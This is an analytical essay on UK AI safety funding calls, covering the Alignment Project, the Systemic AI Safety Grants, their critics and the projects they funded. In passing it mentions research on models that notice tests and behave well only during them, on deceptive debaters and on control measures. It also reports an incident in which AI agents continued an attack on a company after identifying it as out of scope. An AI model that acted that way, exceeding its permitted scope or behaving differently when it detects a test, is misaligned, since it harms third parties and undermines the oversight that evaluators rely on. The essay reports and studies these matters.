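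A funder could reasonably leave most questions about pay and job losses to labour law and economics. A labour inspector can enforce a minimum wage, which an alignment researcher cannot, and economists have better tools for measuring changes in employment. The tenancy example is an exception, because whether piece rates distort a model's training data is a question about the reliability of an alignment method, and no inspector has any reason to investigate it. A funder could also help without widening its scope, by requiring grant holders to report how many raters they used and what they paid them.

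The case for including workers where AI is deployed depends on what they do. In the invented council, overworked advisers let most of the errors through, so research on their workload was safety research. The loss of their colleagues' jobs was a different kind of harm. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the view that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. They find this view appealing but at odds with how safety researchers and organisations often talk about their field. Under this definition, research on reducing the harm to the dismissed advisers would count as AI safety. The annotators are a harder case because an employer may harm them before there is a finished system that could cause the harm.

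### Ideas, money and motive

To cover institutional power, a funder would have to pay people to study companies, governments and possibly the funder itself. Critics think that without such research, a small group can set the agenda for everyone else without anyone noticing. As evidence, they cite the history of the ideas behind AI safety and the money and organisations that spread those ideas.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the broadest historical argument in a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body. Effective altruists look for ways to do the most good with their money and careers, and longtermists give great weight to people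 who may live in the far future. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the article examines why artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do anything a person can, became such a prominent goal. Gebru and Torres link the movements behind that goal to eugenics.

Torres argued to Hendrix that profit explains why Google, Microsoft and Amazon invested in AI companies, but not why the AI companies exist. Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, had been involved in these movements and believed that superintelligent machines would be the turning point in human history. People in the movements expected such machines to create a utopia or, if badly aligned, to destroy humanity. On this account, AI safety and the leading AI companies have the same origin. A funder of research on aligning AGI may therefore have accepted without debate that somebody should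 build AGI.

Founders' careers and beliefs are reasonable evidence of where an idea came from, but poor evidence of what a researcher or civil servant wants today. Torres acknowledged that many people at these companies reject the ideology or are unaware of their proximity to it. Torres also claimed that "value aligned" means aligned with the movements' own utopia, but that does not match the UK AI Security Institute's phrase "our goals" or Paul Christiano's intent alignment. Bristow and colleagues report that opponents of the TESCREAL critique say the label conflates distinct ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe.

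*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published by Ahmed and her co-authors in the same journal in 2024, concludes that the AI safety community's forums, research, prizes and other activities reinforce one another, and that members' positions in companies, universities and policy organisations give the community a lasting influence on public debate.

In interviews, Ahmed gave more detail about how this happens. She told Overthink that the project began with the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business until the business collapsed in 2022. Some of its grants released computer science professors from teaching for a term to do research. She also described 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to effective altruism, whose job board listed posts at AI companies and in the UK government. Boot camps, fellowships and student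 groups bring in newcomers, often from computing, mathematics or engineering. Researchers post work on forums without peer review, and others quickly build on it.

Jacob Metcalf, who edited the *First Monday* special issue with Burrell, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist organisations spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress. He argued that this spending crowds out other views.

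This work describes well the routes by which donors could influence research, but it does not measure how much they did. Measuring that would require comparing researchers who received grants with similar applicants who narrowly missed out. Ahmed and her co-authors chose not to examine other communities in depth, so the study cannot show that AI safety is more closed or better organised than AI ethics. The AI safety community kept growing after the Future Fund collapsed, so it did not depend on that one donor, though it may have depended on several.

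The interviews give little support to claims of bad faith. Ahmed told Overthink that most of the people she had interviewed were "very earnest", and that not all of them identified as effective altruists. She told Hendrix that some professors treated a Future Fund award as just another grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. A donor could therefore redirect a professor's work without changing the professor's beliefs. More troublingly, she and her colleagues had seen forum posts that advised people not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. The posts show that some members wanted to hide an affiliation, but not how many did so, or that their work was unsound.

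Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes a milder criticism, which does not address motive. It suggests that researchers worried about existential risk left behind academia's baggage, and perhaps some of its strengths, when they built their own intellectual ecosystem. Ahmed also disputes that AI safety is still neglected, an assumption that some funders have used to justify specialising in it.

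### Who decides what counts as aligned

LaCroix argues that power matters even if everyone means well. LaCroix borrows the principal–agent problem from economics, in which a principal asks an agent to act on its behalf. Here the AI system is the agent, and things can go wrong in three ways. The system may have the wrong objective, people may be unable to see or check what it is doing, or it may serve some principals at the expense of others.

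Predictive policing, which Großmann also uses as an example, has all three faults. The arrest records behind the model measure police activity better than crime. Residents bear the consequences, but they cannot inspect the model and are the least able to get it corrected. LaCroix therefore thinks that nobody can solve alignment once and for all, and that institutions have to keep deciding whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". He suggests review boards and liability rules to control objectives, audits and incident reports to make systems easier to check, and public consultation to widen the group whose interests count.

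As an example of what can happen when nobody asks who decides, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reports that the European Parliament uses Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives, relying on the company's claim that its training method aligns them with human values. According to the paper, nobody had independently evaluated that claim. The paper also mentions the UK's Alignment Project as an example of government money for alignment, but does not analyse its call. Three of the six authors work at Google or Google DeepMind, so this criticism does not come only from outside the industry. Ahmed is another author, and the paper cites her earlier study, so the two should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

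LaCroix's conclusion that alignment is mainly a problem of governance is stronger than his argument supports. Alignment researchers already work on bad objectives and on systems people cannot check, and LaCroix says his framework complements theirs. He also says that progress on one problem does not guarantee progress on the others. That includes governance, since a fair vote on a system's goals would not ensure that the system learned them. His categories also obscure differences in power. He calls people who build, sell or use a system "shareholders" and the people it affects "stakeholders", which puts a company's owners and its ordinary customers in the same group.

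Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, whose work LaCroix discusses, offer a different answer to who decides. They argue that people who disagree about values may still agree on a fair procedure for choosing them. LaCroix accepts that this could reduce conflict over authority, but replies that the chosen objective might still be a poor proxy and that powerful participants would have more influence over the procedure. Funders could therefore support research on how to design such a procedure and check that a system follows the result, a topic that is partly technical and partly political.

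Andrew Critch, who works on extinction risk from AI within the alignment community, similarly argues that no technical advance in alignment is safe in itself, because its effects depend on who receives it. A user can ask an obedient system to help build a dangerous one. Tools for understanding models help developers build new models faster. Companies also use better control over their models almost immediately, in products and in their own development work, so Critch thinks progress in alignment nearly always speeds up AI. He does not assume this is always bad, because a delay could let computing power accumulate for a later system to exploit suddenly. But he wants technical researchers to think explicitly about how others will apply their work.

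Critch's argument does not depend on anyone's ideology. It suggests that any funding call could ask applicants to name the likely first users of their results and describe what those users would do with them. For some projects, the first users would be AI companies, including some that help fund the research.

Supporters of narrow alignment research can accept these criticisms and still defend their work. If the greatest danger is a powerful system that nobody can control, research on obedience helps on balance, even though some of the people giving orders will have bad aims. But the same research could do net harm if the greater danger is controllable systems used by such people. To choose between these positions, a funder has to estimate both risks. The estimates would be rough, since people struggle to explain a technology's social effects even in hindsight, and applicants would often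 be guessing about future users.

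## The Alignment Project: a call about misaligned systems

When UK AISI opened the Alignment Project in July 2025, it focused on the danger of powerful systems that nobody can control. In *Our priority research areas*, it said it wanted to fund "mitigations to safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems". That focus shapes most of the call, including the role social scientists can play.

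### Two questions about what AI systems might do

AISI accepted projects that addressed either of two questions. The first, from the field of AI control, is how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger "our collective security" even if they attempt them. The second, from alignment, is how to design systems that do not attempt such actions.

In both questions the AI system is the actor, so the focus is on what the system might do rather than on the organisation that uses it. The Hugging Face incident fits the alignment question almost exactly, since OpenAI's agents continued an attack on another company after identifying it as out of scope. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal fits badly, because the risk classification system did not attempt anything and it was officials who accused families of fraud. A researcher seeking funding to study that failure would have to present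 it as a dangerous action by the software, which would leave out the officials' role.

A reviewer might well call the invented council assistant misaligned if it had learned to reassure residents instead of informing them, but not if it simply made mistakes.

The words "our collective security" narrow the scope further, by the size of the harm. AISI did not define the phrase in its list of priorities, but few people would apply it to several hundred residents who miss out on a benefit, however much the money matters to them. AISI sounded more flexible when an applicant asked whether grants would go only to the listed areas. It replied that the fund was also open to "innovative topics relevant to AI safety".

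The text therefore supports the critics' claim that alignment funders locate the problem in the model, but UK AISI has not claimed that fixing models is enough. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it called alignment "a crucial subset" of the challenge of making powerful systems do what people intend. It also funds work on social risks through a separate grants programme.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, made a broader promise in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, saying that the fund supported work crucial to AI delivering its benefits "safely, confidently and for everyone". Alignment could be crucial to that aim but not enough, because a system could do exactly what its operator intended while enriching only the operator. Neither research question concerns who receives the benefits.

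### Many disciplines, one problem

UK AISI arranged its research agenda by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives examples of these disciplines: computational complexity theory, economic theory and game theory, cognitive science, and information theory and cryptography. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, AISI said it needed expertise from researchers who might never have considered alignment before.

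The call invites researchers from different disciplines to work on the same problem. An economist can bring methods for designing incentives, and a psychologist can bring experiments on judgement, but AISI did not ask either of them whether it had chosen the right problem. This is a normal way to run applied research, and it is efficient if the funder has chosen well, but the critics doubt that AISI has.

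The same limit applies to non-technical work, which the UK AI Security Institute welcomed if it fitted the fund's priorities. The fund is therefore open to more methods and professions, but not to more subjects. A lawyer could propose rules on the evidence that developers must give regulators to show that a system will not deceive its operators. A political scientist could study how rival states might inspect each other's systems for dangerous behaviour. Both proposals deal with misaligned systems, whereas a study of how well-behaved systems shift power from staff to employers does not.

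The criteria do leave some room for policy research. On its web page for applicants, the UK AI Security Institute listed policy recommendations among the outputs that could make a project "actionable". In the PDF guidance, it left them out under that heading and asked for outputs in line with the research priorities, but it mentioned insights for policymakers as one way for a proposal to show its relevance.

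AISI excluded no subject by name, and its explicit prohibitions concern costs, such as lobbying and staff training. The application form, however, required applicants to choose the priority area that their project mostly addressed. It also asked for a problem statement of up to 500 words, in which AISI suggested that they explain why the problem was relevant to its priorities. A sociologist of work could complete this form, but she would probably have to present her project as a contribution to cognitive science or another listed field.

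In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, UK AISI explained that it had deliberately focused on areas that the AI safety community underrates. This is an argument from neglectedness, the idea that money does more good where few others are spending it. It cannot explain why fairness and labour are absent, because the critics complain that the AI safety community underrates those too. To justify leaving them out, AISI must also assume that they have too little to do with misalignment.

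Some areas of the agenda are much more detailed than others, and the Alignment Project attributed most of the difference to what its own teams and collaborators had worked on. It asked readers not to mistake detail for importance, and pointed them to lists of problems by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research for more ideas. Anthropic helps pay for the fund, and UK AISI names Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, as one of its advisers. Newcomers who used these lists would have learned about alignment from organisations already working on it, two of which develop AI models.

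### Human judgement as a source of error

The clearest opening for social scientists is in the cognitive science part of the agenda, which deals with how to train a model that knows more than the people who rate its work. In *Cognitive Science*, UK AISI gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell by reading it whether it will run. The judges' preferences are still used to train the model, so their consistent mistakes can end up in its behaviour. "Scalable oversight" is researchers' term for correctly rewarding a system for work that people cannot efficiently check.

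AISI lists limited attention, cognitive biases, faulty reasoning and moral blind spots among the reasons raters make mistakes. It treats this as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules that lead imperfect participants to a good result. Its suggested projects include giving more weight to confident raters, pooling several people's judgements, letting raters discuss an answer before scoring it, and varying the time they have to think. AISI also wants to know whether raters ignore an AI assistant's advice or follow it uncritically.

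AISI says that a 2019 paper by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, inspired the problems on this list, and it recommends the paper to applicants. Irving and Askell concentrated on debate, in which two capable models argue against each other and a person who knows less than either of them decides which is right. Debate can fail because of the judge even if the models perform as intended, so its supporters have to study people. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Irving was AISI's chief scientist when the fund opened, and the call extended his own earlier proposal.

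Experiments with people have already changed the debate method. Where language models are not yet capable enough to debate, researchers can have people play the debaters. UK AISI cites human studies at OpenAI in 2020 in which dishonest debaters won by using ambiguous language or by building long arguments with a hard-to-find flaw. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed cross-examination to address the ambiguity. It relies on snapshots of a debater's earlier state, which researchers can take of a model but only imitate with a person. A 2023 human study did not use cross-examination, and AISI asks applicants to find out whether the technique's benefit holds up. It also wants the first human trial of prover-estimator debate, a newer version that theorists designed to address the hidden flaws.

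This is real social science, and it could show that a popular alignment method does not work. But it assumes, as AISI states openly, that each output has a quality that someone could in theory know, even if the raters cannot see it. That assumption suits code, because a program either does its job or doesn't, but not the question about care for an elderly parent. Most of the minority raters in that example preferred family care, and no test could show that they were mistaken. AISI suggests giving less weight to poorly calibrated raters, meaning those whose confidence does not match how often they are right, but calibration can't be measured on the care question because it has no answer key.

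AISI comes close to asking whose judgement should count when it describes representative democracy as a special case of weaker judges aligning a stronger agent. The comparison works for voters who want competent government but lack an official's expertise. But elections also settle conflicts between voters who want different things, and assuming a knowable right answer leaves those conflicts out of the problem.

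### Three studies of annotators

Pay can enter this framework too, if it affects the errors. Suppose that five annotators each choose the better of two answers about tenancy law, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A developer who goes with the majority does better than any one of them:

chance that at least three of five are right = 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 84%

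Now suppose that a contractor pays per comparison, so all five annotators skim. In 30% of the pairs the wrong answer sounds more confident and everyone chooses it, while in the rest everyone chooses correctly. Each annotator is still right 70% of the time, but so is the majority, and hiring 500 more people on the same terms would not change that. Pooling judgments removes mistakes that people make separately, but not mistakes they share, such as those a payment scheme could cause.

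A researcher might therefore propose any of three studies to the Alignment Project. The first would test whether confidence weighting or discussion reduces annotators' errors. The researcher would not need to argue that this study fits the call, because AISI lists both ideas.

She could also test whether hourly pay produces more accurate ratings than piece rates. AISI's suggested problems include time to reflect, though not pay. Since her study would measure systematic error in a training signal, a reviewer would have little reason to reject it as irrelevant.

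Her third option would be to interview annotators about their pay, whether they can refuse disturbing material, and what happens when they try to negotiate together. But this study would measure income and bargaining position, neither of which is a risk from a misaligned system. A proposal has to pass all five of AISI's criteria, so it would be rejected if it failed on relevance alone.

The researcher could save the third study by changing its question. Annotators on insecure contracts may keep quiet about a faulty instruction because complaining could lose them work. If they all follow it instead, thousands of ratings will be wrong in the same direction. She could plant an error in the guidelines and compare how many annotators report it with and without protection from dismissal. The study would then test bargaining position as a possible cause of misalignment, and the proposal would have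 a fair chance. A reviewer might judge these studies differently, because AISI promised to decide unclear cases individually.

The call covers labour as a cause of bad training data but not as a subject in its own right, which limits what the new question can address. If protected and unprotected annotators report the error equally often, the call gives no reason to continue the research, even if all of them earn less than the minimum wage. If insecure contracts do cause errors, a company could satisfy an alignment funder by replacing the annotators with a model. A funder who wanted the original interview study would have to change the scope clause, because accepting non-technical methods does not bring the study's subject into scope.

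### Who applied and who decided

The formal barriers to applying were fairly low. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) required lead applicants to have an employment contract, but told independent researchers that it could match them with a host organisation to administer the grant. Experience mattered more. AISI welcomed people who were just beginning to explore alignment in its guidance, but warned in the clarification document that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work "in the field". Whether a labour researcher's twenty years of publications counted as evidence might depend on which field the reviewer had in mind.

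UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 at the first stage and funded 60 of those. At least 94% of the unsuccessful applications therefore failed at the first stage, when reviewers had only a short expression of interest, and never reached the independent panel that assessed full proposals.

AISI also planned a quick first stage, with a deadline of 10 September and a shortlist about a week later. It set this schedule before it knew how many people would apply, and it may have taken longer. Unsuccessful applicants received no individual feedback, so a sociologist whose proposal failed would not have learned whether the reviewers thought it irrelevant, impractical or weaker than others. AISI's published totals do not break down rejections by subject or reason.

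The UK government said the winners came from eight countries but did not name them in its announcement. The drop from 42 countries to eight is hard to interpret without the number of applications from each country. If most of the 800 applications came from a few countries with large research universities, a fair review could have produced the same result.

AI companies could in principle influence which applications are funded. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which sells computing power, backed the fund from the start, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. UK AISI allows each funder in the coalition, including these companies, to score applications by its own criteria, but its guidance does not list those criteria. A foundation with a narrow legal purpose may need this rule to check where its money goes, but the rule would also let a company decline to pay for a study of its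 own contractors. The company could not veto the study, because another member of the coalition could still fund it.

OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the £27 million total. The company says its money does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" that the fund can support. This is plausible for the first round, because AISI had drawn up its shortlist in the autumn and OpenAI announced its grant in February. If the whole fund went to the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000, and OpenAI's contribution would cover about twelve. OpenAI's statement does not cover Anthropic or Amazon, which belonged to the coalition while reviewers were at work. Nothing in the published record shows that either company changed a decision.

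A company could also benefit after the awards. Grant holders own their results, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) required them to give the Alignment Project a free, worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. AISI could therefore share a useful method with developers, including those that help pay for the fund. This may be what a public funder of safety research should do, since a safety method protects people only if developers use it. Andrew Critch wants researchers to ask who will use their results first, and for many of these projects the answer is fairly predictable. AISI said only that restrictions on publication would depend on the project and the source of the money. An applicant who wanted to study a company in the coalition would need to settle the publication terms before accepting a grant.

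Seven advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus. They include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Shafi Goldwasser, Zico Kolter and Andrea Lincoln, and the psychologist and neuroscientist Marcelo Mattar. None of the seven holds a listed post in sociology, law or political science. In UK AISI's published endorsements, Goldwasser and Lincoln praised the project for seeking provable guarantees of alignment, an approach that suits questions about algorithms better than questions about employers.

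Bengio also founded LawZero, which won a grant. His two roles illustrate the critics' point about authority, because he helps set the direction of the fund and also leads research that fits it. They are not evidence of a biased decision, since AISI had promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of review and its guidance gives the advisers no role in choosing awards.

### What the grants paid for

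The awards may be broader than the call's text. AISI says they span mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. But we cannot tell from their disciplines what the researchers study, since an economist or a computer scientist could study either a model or a hospital.

Announcements by AISI and two research organisations, CIFAR in Canada and the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, describe eight of the 60 projects in enough detail to classify them. Here, a project's unit of analysis is whatever it sets out to explain, measure or change. If a project aims to make society safer by changing how a model learns, its unit is the model.

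| Project | Lead | Unit of analysis |
|---|---|---|
| A system that proposes hypotheses and checks them | LawZero | Model |
| A training method with more predictable results | Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | Model |
| Whether corrective training can stop misbehaviour that appears after deployment | Linglong Kong | Model |
| Simulated physics data as a test of how models learn | Yonatan Kahn | Model |
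| Estimates of failures too rare for ordinary tests to find | Bei Jiang | Model |
| Whether models notice that someone is testing them | Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping | Model |
| Safety guarantees for several AI agents working together | Zhijing Jin | Group of AI systems |
| Incentives, information and rules around deployed AI | Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris | System in use |

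Six of the eight projects study models. LawZero's project is typical in that it aims to build safety into the system's design. Its Scientist AI has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning. The developers also train the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it deceives anyone or follows a hidden agenda. The ELLIS Institute (2026) will spend two years studying whether models detect when they are being tested. This is a basic problem for anyone who relies on testing, because a model that recognises a test might behave well only during it.

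The classification depends somewhat on the rule used. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes Kong as studying misalignment that emerges after people start using a system. A rule based on where the problem appears would move his project from the model to the deployment context. But his remedy is further training, which Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where he is a fellow, describes as correcting the behaviour in real time. He does not propose to study the organisations that use the system.

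Jin's project addresses part of Großmann's objection that well-behaved systems can produce bad results together. She plans to use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to derive guarantees about groups of agents that act without supervision. Großmann also worries about institutions and how they respond. As Brooks describes it, Jin's project addresses that concern only by offering tools to policymakers and developers.

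Bergemann and Morris's project comes closest to what the critics want. They model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs follow. They also study "memory design", which starts from the fact that developers can make a system forget. Unlike a human adviser, an AI adviser could forget a client's secret, and that might change what the client is willing to reveal. UK AISI says that the researchers also hope to design institutions and "rules of the game" for deployed systems. The award is evidence against the claim that the Alignment Project funds only work on models.

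Still, a project can examine rules without examining who gets to write them. AISI expects the results to help policymakers and developers govern AI behaviour, and so takes their authority as given. None of the eight descriptions is mainly about unequal treatment of different groups, annotators' working conditions, or the power of AI companies.

Eight projects are too few to estimate proportions for all 60. AISI chose three of them to illustrate the range of the portfolio, which probably makes them more varied than a random sample, and four come from a single country's funding body. The other 52 could include several studies of deployment, or none. The eight do show that the call's wording did not limit reviewers to funding work on models, but none is a grant for fairness or labour.

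Members of the coalition may also support those subjects elsewhere. The CIFAR headlines listed with Brooks's article include an award of more than $1 million for "sociotechnical challenges in AI safety" in March 2026 and new research networks on linguistic inequality and on synthetic evidence in the legal system. Linguistic inequality is a question of fairness, and CIFAR treated it as part of AI safety. The lack of such projects among its four Alignment Project grants therefore reflects the scope of this fund more than CIFAR's priorities.

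### Plans for a second round

When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the awards in February 2026, it said that applications for another round would open that summer, and its website still gave that date in March. By 13 August, AISI had changed the notice to say that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It expected to offer further academic grants, however, and referred readers to its general grants page.

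AISI gave no reason in the notice. The change does not show that it had lost interest in alignment or accepted any criticism of the call. Critics who hoped for a broader scope clause in the summer had no new text to examine, and researchers who had been revising rejected proposals for the second round could not submit them.

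## The Systemic AI Safety Grants: a separate call for social risks

Michelle Donelan, then UK technology secretary, announced another government fund at the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024, more than a year before AISI opened the Alignment Project. The fund covered much of what the later call leaves out. According to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*, the money would broaden the institute's remit beyond testing models to studying how institutions and infrastructure could adapt to AI.

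The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), guidance of the same date, says that AISI had so far concentrated on how people could misuse models and how models could cause accidental harm. It adds that the risks "depend not just on the models themselves, but on the systems and infrastructure" around them. Critics make the same claim about where the risks lie, and here a funder made it in its own guidance. The government put Shahar Avin, on secondment from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, in charge of the programme with AISI's research director, Christopher Summerfield. The choice of Avin fits the view of Bristow and colleagues that the safety and ethics communities overlap.

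The call opened on 15 October 2024, after Peter Kyle had replaced Donelan. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* announced £4 million for the first phase, to fund around 20 projects of up to £200,000 each, with the rest of the £8.5 million to follow in later phases. The UK AI Safety Institute gave grant holders 12 months to spend the money.

Kyle said he wanted to speed up AI adoption and that public trust was central to doing so. That is a good reason to study safe deployment, but it gives little encouragement to researchers who suspect that some services should not use AI at all. Jenna Burrell complained that fairness research neglects the question of whether to use AI at all. AISI did not exclude this question, and it invited applicants to work out how much reliance on AI is acceptable for a given task.

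### Model safety and systemic safety

*Systemic AI Safety Grants*, the AI Safety Institute's (AISI) FAQ for applicants, defined systemic AI safety as the attempt to safeguard societies and their key infrastructure from present and future risks that arise when people deploy AI. Model safety "seeks to make the models themselves safer", for example by testing them for harmful capabilities and developing technical fixes. AISI described the two as connected and said it would invest in both.

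In its launch post, the AI Security Institute used cyberattacks to illustrate how systemic research differs from model testing. Testing a model can show how much it helps an attacker. Systemic research examines how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to such an attack and how to reduce that vulnerability, perhaps by using AI for defence.

AISI openly drew on the critics' work. In a companion document for applicants, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, it cited Weidinger and colleagues for sociotechnical research and Dobbe for the engineering of safe systems. The launch post also cited *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*. But Weidinger and colleagues' framework includes tests of models, while AISI excluded work on models from the programme.

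In the companion document, AISI used AI-generated misinformation to illustrate the call's scope. Building users' trust in legitimate content, even while AI outputs remain unreliable, was in scope, but fine-tuning a model to state facts more accurately was not. Donelan's department had given a similar example in May, suggesting intervention on the platforms that spread fake images.

Suppose a newspaper attaches a digital signature to each of its photographs, and a reader's browser checks the signature and shows where the picture came from. The scheme works whichever model produced the fakes, whereas fine-tuning improves only the models whose developers choose to do it. A researcher on a systemic project would also have to study weaknesses in the scheme that no test of a model would reveal: platforms may strip out the signature, readers may ignore the label, and people may disbelieve an honest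 witness who posts an unsigned photograph.

### Jobs, bias and market power in the call

AISI listed ten sectors, from education to water supply, and five problems that cut across society, and told applicants that the list was not exhaustive. Labour is on the list as a subject in its own right. Under the economy heading, AISI asked which interventions could encourage AI that complements workers' tasks instead of replacing them, so that workers across the income range become more valuable. It also asked whether AI could help people retrain.

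The invented council cut advisers' posts and replaced them with its benefits assistant. It could instead have let the assistant draft routine replies, giving the advisers more time for interviews and appeals. AISI noted that a technology's effect on jobs depends partly on how firms are organised, so a study of why employers choose one arrangement or the other would fit the call well. Under this call, unlike the Alignment Project, a researcher may study the loss of the advisers' jobs as a harm in itself.

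The examples do not include annotators, probably because systemic safety is defined as covering risks that arise with deployment, and most annotators do their work before then. Developers also collect ratings after launch, so a determined applicant might have argued that annotation qualifies. But the interview study of annotators' pay and bargaining position, which did not fit the Alignment Project, does not fit well here either.

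AISI mentioned bias under several sectors:

- In emergency services, AI might reinforce societal biases or send help to the wrong places.
- In transport, biased systems might affect urban planning and people's access to services.
- In law, some people might gain from AI tools while others have no access to them.
- In insurance, AISI wanted better pricing both of rare catastrophes and of "ongoing harms that impact specific communities".

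In each case AISI treated bias as a problem for a public service or a market. A researcher could have proposed measuring which callers an AI-assisted ambulance service fails and designing a check to catch those failures. Retraining the model to remove the bias would have been harder to justify, because AISI distinguished the programme from "interventions that focus on AI models themselves".

AISI asked two direct questions about institutional power: how market structure affects the systemic risks of advanced AI, and how existing power dynamics shape people's interaction with AI and their reliance on it. The first question has a precise technical side. Suppose ten banks use AI to screen payments, and each bank's model fails on 1% of days, independently of the others.

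chance that all ten fail on the same day, with separate models = 0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

If all ten buy the same model from one supplier, and it fails everywhere at once, the chance that all ten fail on a given day is 1%, or three to four days a year. In both cases an average of one bank is affected every ten days, so the difference would not show up in statistics on individual banks. A regulator could respond by requiring some banks to keep a second supplier.

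In this calculation, concentration is a danger to the payment system. Critics of institutional power would also want to know who sets the supplier's priorities, what the banks' customers can do about those priorities and who pays when the model fails. A second supplier with the same priorities would satisfy the regulator but not these critics. AISI came closer to their concern in a passage on food, water and energy that mentioned fears that AI could encourage further centralisation of "production and control", but it linked those fears to the risk of failure or attack.

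Applicants also had to work within a time horizon of two to five years. AISI was open to any plausible assumption about how the technology would develop in that period and was less interested in highly advanced capabilities that might take much longer. It expected wider use of AI, more systems acting on behalf of users, and more interactions between models. The Hugging Face incident, in which many AI agents cooperated on an attack, came 21 months after the call opened, slightly earlier than the two-to-five-year range.

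The call covered present harms, since the AI Safety Institute (AISI) asked for work on "both ongoing and anticipated risks". Critics may have had more trouble with the limit on the first phase, which covered only the challenges that "Frontier AI" poses, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Much of the best evidence about unfair institutions concerns simpler software, such as the Dutch risk classification system or the scores that courts use for defendants. Under a strict reading, researchers would have had to show that the same thing could happen with newer models. AISI probably did not read the limit so strictly, because its examples include traffic prediction and road maintenance.

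### Three hundred applications and 20 grants

The project lead had to work for an eligible UK organisation, which could be a university, business, public body or civil society group. Foreign researchers could join as co-leads, and up to 30% of a grant could go abroad. Unaffiliated scholars could not apply, so this call was more restrictive than the Alignment Project, which helped independent researchers find a host.

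AISI, however, made an unusual effort to find people it did not know. Its stated goals included supporting groups "we have little awareness of or so far underestimated". It assigned the first review to people outside both AISI and UK Research and Innovation, the public body that ran the process through two of its councils. It also reserved the right to use partial randomisation, which decides some of the places on a shortlist by chance.

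A lottery might help an outsider. Suppose reviewers of 300 proposals agree that 50 are excellent and 150 are weak, but cannot rank the other 100, and only 32 places are left. A slight preference for familiar topics could then decide all 32. A lottery would give each of the 100 a 32% chance, so familiarity would no longer matter within that group, though it would still affect who gets into it. AISI had said only that it might use a lottery, and its later account of the selection does not mention one.

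The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* reports that over 150 external reviewers cut more than 300 applications to a shortlist of 82. An expert panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of NCC Group, then assessed the shortlist for merit and potential impact. AISI chose the final 20. Its announcement does not give the panel's ranking, so readers cannot tell how closely AISI followed it.

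Fewer than 7% of applicants won a grant, close to the Alignment Project's rate of under 8%. But about a quarter of the applicants for systemic grants reached the panel, compared with roughly an eighth in the Alignment Project, where experts chosen by AISI conducted the first review. A sociologist with an unfamiliar proposal therefore had a better chance in the systemic call of getting a full review from people who did not work for the funder.

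Universities took part in 17 of the 20 winning projects. The other three went to the Alan Turing Institute, the Health and Safety Executive with a partner, and Newtons Tree. AISI named no trade union or community group among the award holders, although some may have joined as partners. The Turing Institute was one of the programme's delivery partners in the Seoul announcement, but AISI no longer listed it as one when the call opened.

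### What the 20 titles suggest

AISI published the title of each project and a short summary of the portfolio. Titles are a rough guide to content, and several projects could go in more than one row of this table.

| Main subject | Projects | Who leads them, and on what |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and their skills | 3 | Gina Neff on workplace capabilities to counter systemic risks; Caitlin Bentley and colleagues on workforce development; Brian Sheil and colleagues on AI in the public sector |
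| Institutions and professions | 5 | Carl Macrae on investigating incidents; Martin Thomson and Richard Waine on high-hazard industries; Haris Shuaib on oversight in clinics; John Keers and colleagues on judges' decisions; Farhana Ferdousi Liza and colleagues on resilience and accountability |
| Public information | 2 | Alexander Babuta and colleagues on disinformation during security incidents; Michael Bronstein and colleagues on AI agents for checking information |
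| Privacy | 2 | Mark McGill and colleagues on wearable devices; Shoaib Ehsan and colleagues on models that work out where a photograph was taken |
| Behaviour of AI agents | 4 | Adel Bibi and colleagues on agents in operating systems; Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone and colleagues on games; Syed Zaidi and colleagues on telecoms; Yali Du on cooperation |
| Other technical work | 4 | Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang on hard choices; Marios Kogias and Hamed Haddadi on confidential computing; Qian Lu and colleagues on synthetic data for autonomous vehicles; Alexander Serb and Themis Prodromakis on investment guidance |

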